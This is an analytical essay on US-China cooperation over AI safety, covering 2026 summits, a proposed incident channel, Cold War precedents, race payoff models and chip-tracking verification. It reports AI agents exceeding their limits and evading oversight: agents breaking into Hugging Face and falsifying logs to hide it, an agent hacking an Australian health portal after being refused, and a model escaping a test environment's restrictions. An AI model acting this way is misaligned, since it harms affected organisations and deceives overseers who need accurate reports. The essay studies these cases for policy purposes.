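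On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither leader had to give up anything to make that statement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes them as also agreeing to avoid building AI into nuclear command and control systems. That would be a far larger commitment. A government can reserve the launch decision for its president and still use AI to interpret radar signals, and an error in that interpretation could lead the president to launch.

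### Three summits in 2026

Official talks on AI then stopped. In May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start an intergovernmental dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the two-year gap remarkable given how fast the technology had moved.

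This time trade negotiators were in charge. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw a practical reason for the change, since the trade teams already met often, but expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, led a first round in September, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. China's commerce ministry announced it in a single sentence (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Someone involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short and that the two governments would take up specific problems in November.

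Xi came to Washington later that month. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that, in the governments' separate accounts, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House used "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, and said both leaders had agreed to use it. Three days later a Chinese spokesman still used "artificial intelligence", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

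The difference between the two names could cause problems. Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI of any kind, but specialists reserve the word for systems well beyond current models. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could take the American name literally and argue that it doesn't cover current models.

A bigger gap is that neither government has published a definition of an incident. The case that most worried officials happened in July 2026, when nearly 700 agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If such agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would have little time to decide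 whether the break-in was an accident or an attack.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology consultant Paul Triolo said unauthorized access of this kind was a likely reason for one government to notify the other. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for passing those reports on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With a threshold that high, they might never discuss an episode like the one involving Hugging Face, which did little lasting damage but gave an early warning. A lower threshold would force companies to reveal more about their systems to a foreign rival. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the rules to include deadlines and consequences for governments that failed to report.

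Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions", which would cover a single drone choosing a target, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would not cover the drone.

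No written statement from the summit contains either version, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention armed forces. Human involvement also does not guarantee control, since an officer could approve every machine recommendation within seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, agreed with the two leaders' aim but warned that commanders in wartime could come to depend on such recommendations unless clear rules reserve certain decisions for people.

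The dialogue promised for November was a separate event. Earlier that month Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. United Daily News reported that they had set the meeting for 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still listed it as due that month. In an article beside the listing, Gilad Abiri suggested that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. By then the September agreement had led to an oral understanding between the two leaders, and the questions about the incident channel remained open.

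### The Cold War counterparts

The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, the year after some messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. That promise is the closest precedent for the AI channel, but a nuclear explosion is easier to define than an AI incident, because engineers may need weeks to establish what an AI agent did and why.

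The 1972 incidents-at-sea agreement dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed each other on the open ocean. It required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at its ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. Notification of manoeuvres began in 1975, when the Helsinki agreement asked states to give at least 21 days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 troops. The Stockholm Document later tightened those terms.

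| US-China step on AI | Cold War counterpart | What the counterpart had in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Hotline of 1963 and accident notification of 1971 | Fixed terminals, and a narrow definition of what to report |
| Human control over nuclear use and major military actions | Incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 | Written rules and a yearly review by the two navies |
| Planned exchange on testing models before release | Notification of manoeuvres from 1975 | Numerical thresholds and deadlines |

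These Cold War measures worked by reassuring each side, without cutting forces or weapons. The American and Chinese steps are also meant to reassure, and for now few people expect more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the dialogue a possible confidence-building measure and said the September results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. Kyle Chan considered an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Unlike a hotline, such a treaty would also need a way to check each side's compliance.

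A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence ministry refused a call from the US defence secretary. The navies' yearly meetings may therefore be the better model, because officials who already know each other have less reason to ignore a call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly warns that support from the two presidents will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has offices able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

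### The offer of launch locks

Rivals can also exchange safety technology. A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon that stops anyone from arming it without a code from higher authority. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union, because Americans were safer if no Soviet officer could start a war on his own.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, this worked because both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that American and Soviet experts had already dealt with each other. American experts had no such history with their Chinese or Pakistani counterparts, and RAND concludes that this hindered cooperation on the locks even though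 circumstances tended to favour it. American officials also worried that Pakistan might keep its weapons at higher readiness if it trusted the locks.

RAND infers that Americans should meet Chinese specialists now so that they can cooperate later. Three cases cannot prove this, and the worry about readiness might have stopped an offer to Pakistan regardless of the experts' past contact. But the Soviet case suggests that the contact need not be long or close. When the United States shared the designs, the Pugwash conferences were only a few years old and the two governments had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958.

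A launch lock does not make a missile more accurate, whereas many methods for making AI safer also make it more useful. RAND gives three examples:

- Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. This can make a model more helpful and polite, or more loyal to the Chinese Communist Party.
- A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also serve to train it to carry them out.
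- Research into how models work internally, meant to show whether they are safe, has occasionally led to more efficient designs. These help most where computing power is scarce, as it is in China under American export controls.

One objection is that Chinese researchers will discover the same things anyway. RAND accepts much of this but replies that even a few months' lead could matter if progress becomes much faster. For now it prefers subjects such as risk management, how to define dangerous thresholds, and incident reporting. The United States might learn something about incident reporting from China, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote, in January 2025, already required some of it. China was therefore ahead of the United States in building the domestic system that Triolo thinks both countries need before a channel can work.

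### Sorting safety research by risk

Bucknall and colleagues examine the same problem in more detail. For each of four areas of research, they ask whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Example | A risk of working with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
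| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments shape standards to favour their own industries |
| Infrastructure | Shared software or computing power for safety research | A partner uses it for harmful work or plants a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon | The test reveals sensitive knowledge about weapons |

They judge verification methods and protocols to be the easier areas, without ruling out the other two. A method for confirming how much computing power somebody used doesn't reveal how to build a better model, and protocols mostly contain what all the parties already know. The particular danger with verification is that a partner who helps design the system could hide a flaw in it and later fake compliance. They suggest developing such systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

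By this standard, the two governments chose well when they began with an incident channel, which needs a shared protocol. Bessent's plan to compare testing practices is riskier. Officials would still be discussing protocols if they covered who tests a model, when, and what happens if it fails. But if they exchanged tests for biological or cyber weapons, they would run the risk of revealing sensitive information that both RAND and Bucknall and colleagues describe. The line between the two is not sharp, so a cautious government will stop well before sharing tests.

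Scientists have cooperated much more than their governments. American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, American papers on AI safety have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Most American papers in that field still have no foreign author.

### Safety in parallel

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes the most developed argument for modest aims in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). He calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present, so each country should make its own AI safer for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. The most important decisions would be made within each country, and talks between them would help both improve their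 methods and see what the other is doing.

He accepts that some exchanges would help China's AI industry, and proposes weighing the gains in safety against the gains in capability. A technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If technical exchanges seem too dangerous, officials can discuss general approaches to testing. He also expects the United States to learn from China, where regulators have made companies register and test models, though he does not want it to copy rules that also serve censorship.

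His argument avoids the main difficulty with that of the Palme Commission. In the earlier example, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival is likely enough to show restraint too. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its own model gains by fixing it even if no Chinese company does the same, so no treaty is necessary. This holds as long as making systems safe takes little time. Once a government has to delay an important system for months to make it safe, it will again want to know whether its rival would do the same.

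Sheehan's answer is mutual awareness. Leaders who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume it takes none, which is the worst-case reasoning McNamara described in 1967. Experts who question each other for a few days can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger. The talks would therefore give each government some evidence about what the other might do, without requiring either to believe the other's promises. That evidence is limited because, as Sheehan concedes, officials may understand a risk and still take it. The talks could also reveal that the other side is doing nothing, which would make a race more likely. He allows that the approach might be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

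### The complaint about sanctions

Sheehan insists that the dialogue must not become a negotiation in which China offers more safety in return for more American chips, and he would walk away if that is all Chinese officials want. Xiao objects that Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks but treats China's AI development as a strategic threat and keeps adding sanctions and export controls. In the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model nearly as good as the best American ones, Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies.

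Xiao puts some of the blame on Beijing, which had not published an agenda of its own for the talks and so left the Americans to shape them. China's official vulnerability database had also reported a backdoor in Anthropic's model Claude, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using it. Xiao asks for modest steps, including avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, holding regular meetings of a joint technical group, and naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies as a first step towards a crisis channel.

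On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent was leading the dialogue on AI while his department helped to write it. Xiao had asked Washington to avoid such timing.

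The Palme Commission's advice to separate arms talks from other disputes supports part of each position. A warning about a runaway AI agent is useful to both countries however many chips China can buy, so Beijing would harm itself by withholding one in protest. In July 2024, China similarly suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. But companies use chips to train advanced AI, so a dispute about them is closer to the link between missiles and missile defence at Reykjavik than to a quarrel over Afghanistan. Chinese officials can reasonably suspect that Washington wants China both to be careful with AI and to have less of it.

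Bessent said in the same interview that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Both governments went ahead with the Shenzhen meeting three days after the new chip rules, although China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the rules.

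## Would an AI catastrophe harm both rivals, as nuclear war would?

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI because they think some of its dangers threaten both countries. The Palme Commission's argument began from a similar belief. A nuclear war would have destroyed the country that started it, so each superpower had a selfish interest in the other's restraint. AI gives rivals the same interest only if its worst harms would fall on both and both governments think those harms likely enough to matter.

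### Three kinds of danger

The phrase "AI catastrophe" can mean three dangers. The first is loss of control over AI systems. The second is misuse by third parties, such as a terrorist group that uses AI to design a pathogen. The third is one state's use of AI against the other, for example to disable its defences or find its nuclear weapons.

Of the possible AI catastrophes, loss of control would most plainly harm both rivals. Brundage writes in his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that Washington and Beijing would both be worse off if either one's AI escaped human control altogether. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who reasoned that a threat to humanity's existence also threatens the survival of every state.

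This reasoning applies only to very large disasters. If a Chinese system wrecked Chinese banks and then stopped, only China would be harmed, and some American officials might quietly welcome it. Both countries are in danger when the damage spreads, as it would if a system copied itself across foreign networks or could overpower any army.

Misuse by third parties is also a shared danger. Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, argues that Washington and Beijing should jointly track and neutralize dangerous AI agents built by malicious groups. He cites a warning that a person able to attack power grids or hospitals would trouble governments everywhere, whether that person lived "in Dalian, Dallas, or Delhi". But attackers choose their targets, and China has less to fear from a group that hates only Americans. A pathogen is a clearer example of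 a shared danger, because whoever releases it cannot keep it in one country. The two governments also have reason to care about each other's precautions against theft. Brundage thinks neither wants smaller states or non-state groups to steal the most capable models. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which each country would rather the other guarded well, except in a few unusual cases.

Bessent also named loss of control and misuse by third parties as possible subjects for the dialogue with China. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

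One state's use of AI against the other is different, because one side may gain what the other loses. This possibility is the main reason for a race. It becomes a shared danger only if the conflict escalates. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that a conflict does great damage before any leader can stop it. Both countries would suffer, but from war, the danger the Palme Commission already had in mind.

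Experts disagree about how much one side could gain. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection, doubts that AI could free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. An attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or deliver its weapons by other means, such as smuggling them into cities. If he is right, a nuclear power that lost the AI race would still be too dangerous to invade. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons might still attack first.

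### What American and Chinese experts say

Officials in the United States and China acknowledge that people could lose control of AI. In November 2023 both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The declaration mentioned risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control". *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 comparison of public statements, contains similar warnings from each side. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards committee told companies to be cautious with models able to deceive people or copy themselves.

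China's official guidance has become more specific since then. According to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*, the authorities said in a September 2024 framework that nobody could rule out future AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and seeking power. In the September 2025 version, they added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that they published a third version on 14 September 2026. The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. In October, the state news agency Xinhua reported, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, told two American visitors that both countries had a duty to keep AI under human control and that AI should serve "joint security".

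These statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately expect, because diplomats also use them to present China as responsible. Other statements from the same weeks concern different dangers. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks of AI, including one to the political regime. Chen also warned that two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's infrastructure. His worry about American technology is as much a reason for China to catch up as to cooperate.

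Beijing's rejection of a slowdown is equally hard to interpret, because a government would reject one if it doubted the danger, but also if it feared the danger and expected its rival to race anyway.

The 2024 comparison cannot settle how far the two countries disagree about the likelihood of disaster, because it collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks and deliberately left aside how probable the speakers thought them. It shows that both countries have worried experts, but not how common they are. The same is true of a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026, where Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance discussed runaway AI with two American colleagues. Wong describes the discussion as sound, but Sanders had invited people who take the danger seriously.

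Most published estimates come from outside China. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the median respondent to its 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gave a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or something similar, and 10 per cent on one version of the question. Wong cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within a decade. Other well-known researchers think the chance is effectively zero.

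Critics object to giving such numbers much weight. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. AI Impacts replies that it asked about extinction in several ways and got similar answers. This shows that the result did not depend on the wording, but researchers may still be unable to forecast an unprecedented event.

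There is a little evidence that Chinese researchers are more sceptical about an intelligence explosion. People with experience of the Chinese research community reported widespread doubt about it in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). A professor from China said that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". The interviewers call their international evidence speculative. They also heard similar doubts from Germany and Britain, so the divide may be between Silicon Valley and everywhere else.

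### Harm across borders in 2026

In 2026 AI agents caused minor harm in countries other than their own. The clearest case began on 19 June, Australian time, when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

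The portal refused some of the agent's requests. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Nobody had told it to break in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

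OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. It told the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the event, in an email to an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. An incident channel between governments would not have shortened the first eight weeks of this delay, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agent had done.

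Both American and Chinese models have got past controls. In August the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to NDTV. A rival's technology can also help in responding to such incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff analysed the attack with an open Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the task.

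The Australian case shows that a failure in one country's laboratory can unintentionally affect another country's government. The harm was slight, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The portal was an outdated system, and a human hacker might also have broken into it. Marles also described the agent's contacts with other Australian sites as "entirely normal", which is hard to reconcile with the later account of its attempt at the health institute.

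The episode was also not a full loss of control. The agent acted against its operators' intentions, but there is no sign that OpenAI was unable to stop it, and the company found no lasting access to the server. We cannot infer from this how likely a catastrophe is.

The harm also went in only one direction, since an American company made the mistake and Australians had to deal with it. When one country's pollution drifts over its neighbour, the neighbour has reason to complain, but the polluter has little reason of its own to stop. Common security depends on a failure also hurting the country responsible for it. The incidents are evidence that harm can cross borders, but not that it would be mutual.

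### A race with a risk of catastrophe

The earlier payoff example of common security had no outcome in which both sides were ruined. Adding one shows how much the result depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states can each hold back from building very powerful AI or race to build it. If both hold back, each gets 4. If either races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with −20. (In the earlier examples, *p* was the chance that the rival would hold back.) Without a catastrophe, the winner of the race gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

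A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so it gets on average 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. This is more than 4 when *p* is below 20 per cent. If both race, each wins half the time when there is no catastrophe, so each gets on average 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*. This is more than 4 when *p* is below 4 per cent. A state that holds back while its rival races gets on average −20*p*, since it would suffer a catastrophe too but cannot win.

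| Chance of catastrophe | Both hold back | This state races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 | 9.4 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| 10% | 4 | 7 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 30% | 4 | 1 | −2.5 | −6 |

If the chance of catastrophe, *p*, is 2 per cent, both states would rather race each other than hold back together, so there is no bargain to make. At 10 per cent they face a prisoner's dilemma, and neither can rely on the other's promise to hold back unless somebody can enforce it. At 30 per cent neither wants to race if the other holds back, so each will hold back if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. Restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival holds back is at least (5 − 5*p*)/(25*p* − 1), which is about 54 per cent when *p* is 30 per cent and about 33 per cent when *p* is 40 per cent.

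Common security therefore depends on what each side believes about *p*, and one government that doubts the danger can prevent it. Suppose one government thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent and the other thinks it is 10 per cent. The doubter races whatever its rival does. The worried government expects this, so it races too, because it expects −2.5 from racing and −6 from holding back. The doubter gets 2.5 by its own estimate, less than the 4 it would get if both held back.

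If the researchers' estimates are a guide to *p*, most of them fall in the range where mutual restraint is best but each side is tempted to cheat. The survey median of 5 per cent is just above the lower threshold, and Hinton's range ends at the upper one. But these estimates cover the danger of AI in general, over various periods, while *p* in the example is only the extra danger that a race would create.

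The severity of the catastrophe matters as much as its likelihood. In the 2024 comparison, Congressman Don Beyer says that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction would be too serious to ignore, since events that unlikely do happen. If the catastrophe is valued at −20, a chance that small would not deter anyone from racing. If it is valued at −1,000, the two thresholds fall from 20 and 4 per cent to about 0.6 and 0.1 per cent, and Beyer's figure is enough to make mutual restraint worthwhile. A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, winning might be worth 6 and losing 3. With the catastrophe again valued at −20, racing alone would then be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were below about 8 per cent, and both sides would prefer a race to restraint only if it were below 2 per cent.

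Formal models by other writers give similar results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the risk from racing at 15 per cent and vary the harm from a catastrophe, measured against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas make a race the only stable outcome if the harm is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, the states may settle into either restraint or a race, depending on trust. Above that, each pauses even if the other races. This last result does not appear in the simpler example, where a lone pause does nothing to reduce the danger.

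They also find that when states are unequal, the leader may pause because it is likely to win anyway, while the state behind may race because it sees a chance to overtake. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on the United States to go first.

Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The paper argues that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, but the opinion polls it cites are American. It also assumes that both players know how bad a catastrophe would be, and leaves differences of belief to later work.

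*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips with built-in safeguards, examines the decision to break an existing agreement. It values keeping the agreement at 1 and a catastrophe at 0 for both sides. If losing is also worth 0 and winning is worth 2, a cheater with an even chance of winning gains nothing on average, however small the risk of catastrophe. A cheater with a 90 per cent chance gains on average if that risk is below about 44 per cent. The cheater's chance of winning depends largely on how soon the other side finds out.

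### What everybody knew in 1982

In 1982 nobody on either side seriously doubted what would happen if both superpowers fired their nuclear weapons. Such weapons had destroyed two cities, and scientists had measured the blast and radiation in hundreds of tests. McNamara and the Soviet General Staff had both calculated the consequences. Governments argued about whether a limited war would stay limited and whether deterrence would fail, but Vance and Arbatov could sign the same account of an all-out war.

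No government understands the dangers of AI as well as governments understood those of nuclear war. No AI catastrophe has happened, and the people who build the systems disagree about whether one is possible. Building more warheads made a nuclear war more dangerous, but a disaster still required somebody to launch them, on purpose or by mistake. Building an AI system may itself be dangerous, because people could lose control of it, so a government that waits for proof of the danger may get it too late to act.

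Scientists might narrow the disagreement, as Soviet physicists' doubts about SDI probably helped to calm Gorbachev's fear of it by early 1987. Wong proposes a joint committee of officials and scholars to maintain a list of warning signs, such as AI systems that seek power or act against people, and to share worrying results. Both governments would then judge the same evidence. But that evidence might be reassuring, and in the example, two governments that learned the risk was only 2 per cent would both choose to race.

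Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage and Fearon, argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows what a rival's AI can do, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners. A faster race would shorten the period of uncertainty Kreps describes, but it would also give governments less time to learn how likely a catastrophe is before deciding whether to risk one.

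## Could rivals verify each other's restraint in AI?

Inspections could shorten the period of uncertainty that worries Kreps and make restraint less risky. Cold War inspectors, however, had missiles to look at.

### Why missiles were easy to check

The missiles that the INF Treaty banned were several metres long and travelled on special vehicles. They came from a few known factories, where inspectors could watch the gates. Inspectors also watched missiles being burned, crushed or blown up, and a country could replace a destroyed missile only by building another.

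The hardest case under the INF Treaty was telling the banned SS-20 from the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed and that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the two missiles carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, without opening anything.

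Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that AI has no equivalent test. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Most proposals therefore begin with the physical things that AI needs, above all chips.

### Chips

Few companies can make the chips that train the most capable models. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these sites could count new chips, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk watched for missiles.

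The chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 20.2 million frontier AI chips existed, and it could link 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million untraced, or 5% of the total. The same share of the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty would have been about 130.

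A registry of AI chips' serial numbers, owners and locations would help with verification. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest one for enforcing American export controls. Officials would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A company that had smuggled its chips to another country would struggle to meet the deadline. The burden on honest owners would be small, since data centres already replace about nine chips in every 2,000 each year.

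Chips can also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Engineers have made a rudimentary version work on Nvidia's H100 chip. The method cannot track chips in transit, and an adversary who controlled the servers could falsify the timing.

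Human inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial numbers to replace equipment that had already left, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test whether the machines run.

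Industry and Congress have disagreed about whether chip tracking is practical. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips sold abroad, and in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called its requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia later said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking technology, The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported. Congressional leaders then agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves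 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Governments could learn from these measures how to track chips, but the measures are not mutual. The United States wants to know where other countries keep American-designed chips so that China gets fewer of them. In a treaty between equals, China would also declare the chips it makes, and Chinese inspectors would count chips in the United States.

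### Data centres and their power use

Large data centres can be recognized in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A site a tenth that size has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who report this result, caution that their estimate of the smallest detectable site rests on that single analysis. They also think a determined state might hide a site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

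Electricity records have a similar limit. Data centres use power steadily day and night, while most businesses use less at night. But cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power just as steadily, and a 100-kilowatt site would be hard to find among millions of ordinary customers. States might also try unusual locations, such as underwater, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds it unclear whether underwater sites could work at the scale needed to train the most capable models.

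How much a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs that exceed a set number of arithmetic operations, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁶ in about 290 days. The table gives the time for other cases.

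| Limit on one training run | 1,000 hidden chips | 10,000 hidden chips | 100,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

With a limit of 10²⁶, a cheat would have to hide a large site for most of a year or a very large one for a month. With a limit of 10²⁴, a cheat could break the treaty in a month using a building that looks like a supermarket. Faster chips will shorten all these times. Strict limits protect against more kinds of AI but are much harder to verify. Katzke and Futerman were therefore right that a rival could hardly conceal the largest projects, while Sacks's claim that nobody can verify Chinese promises is more plausible for small ones.

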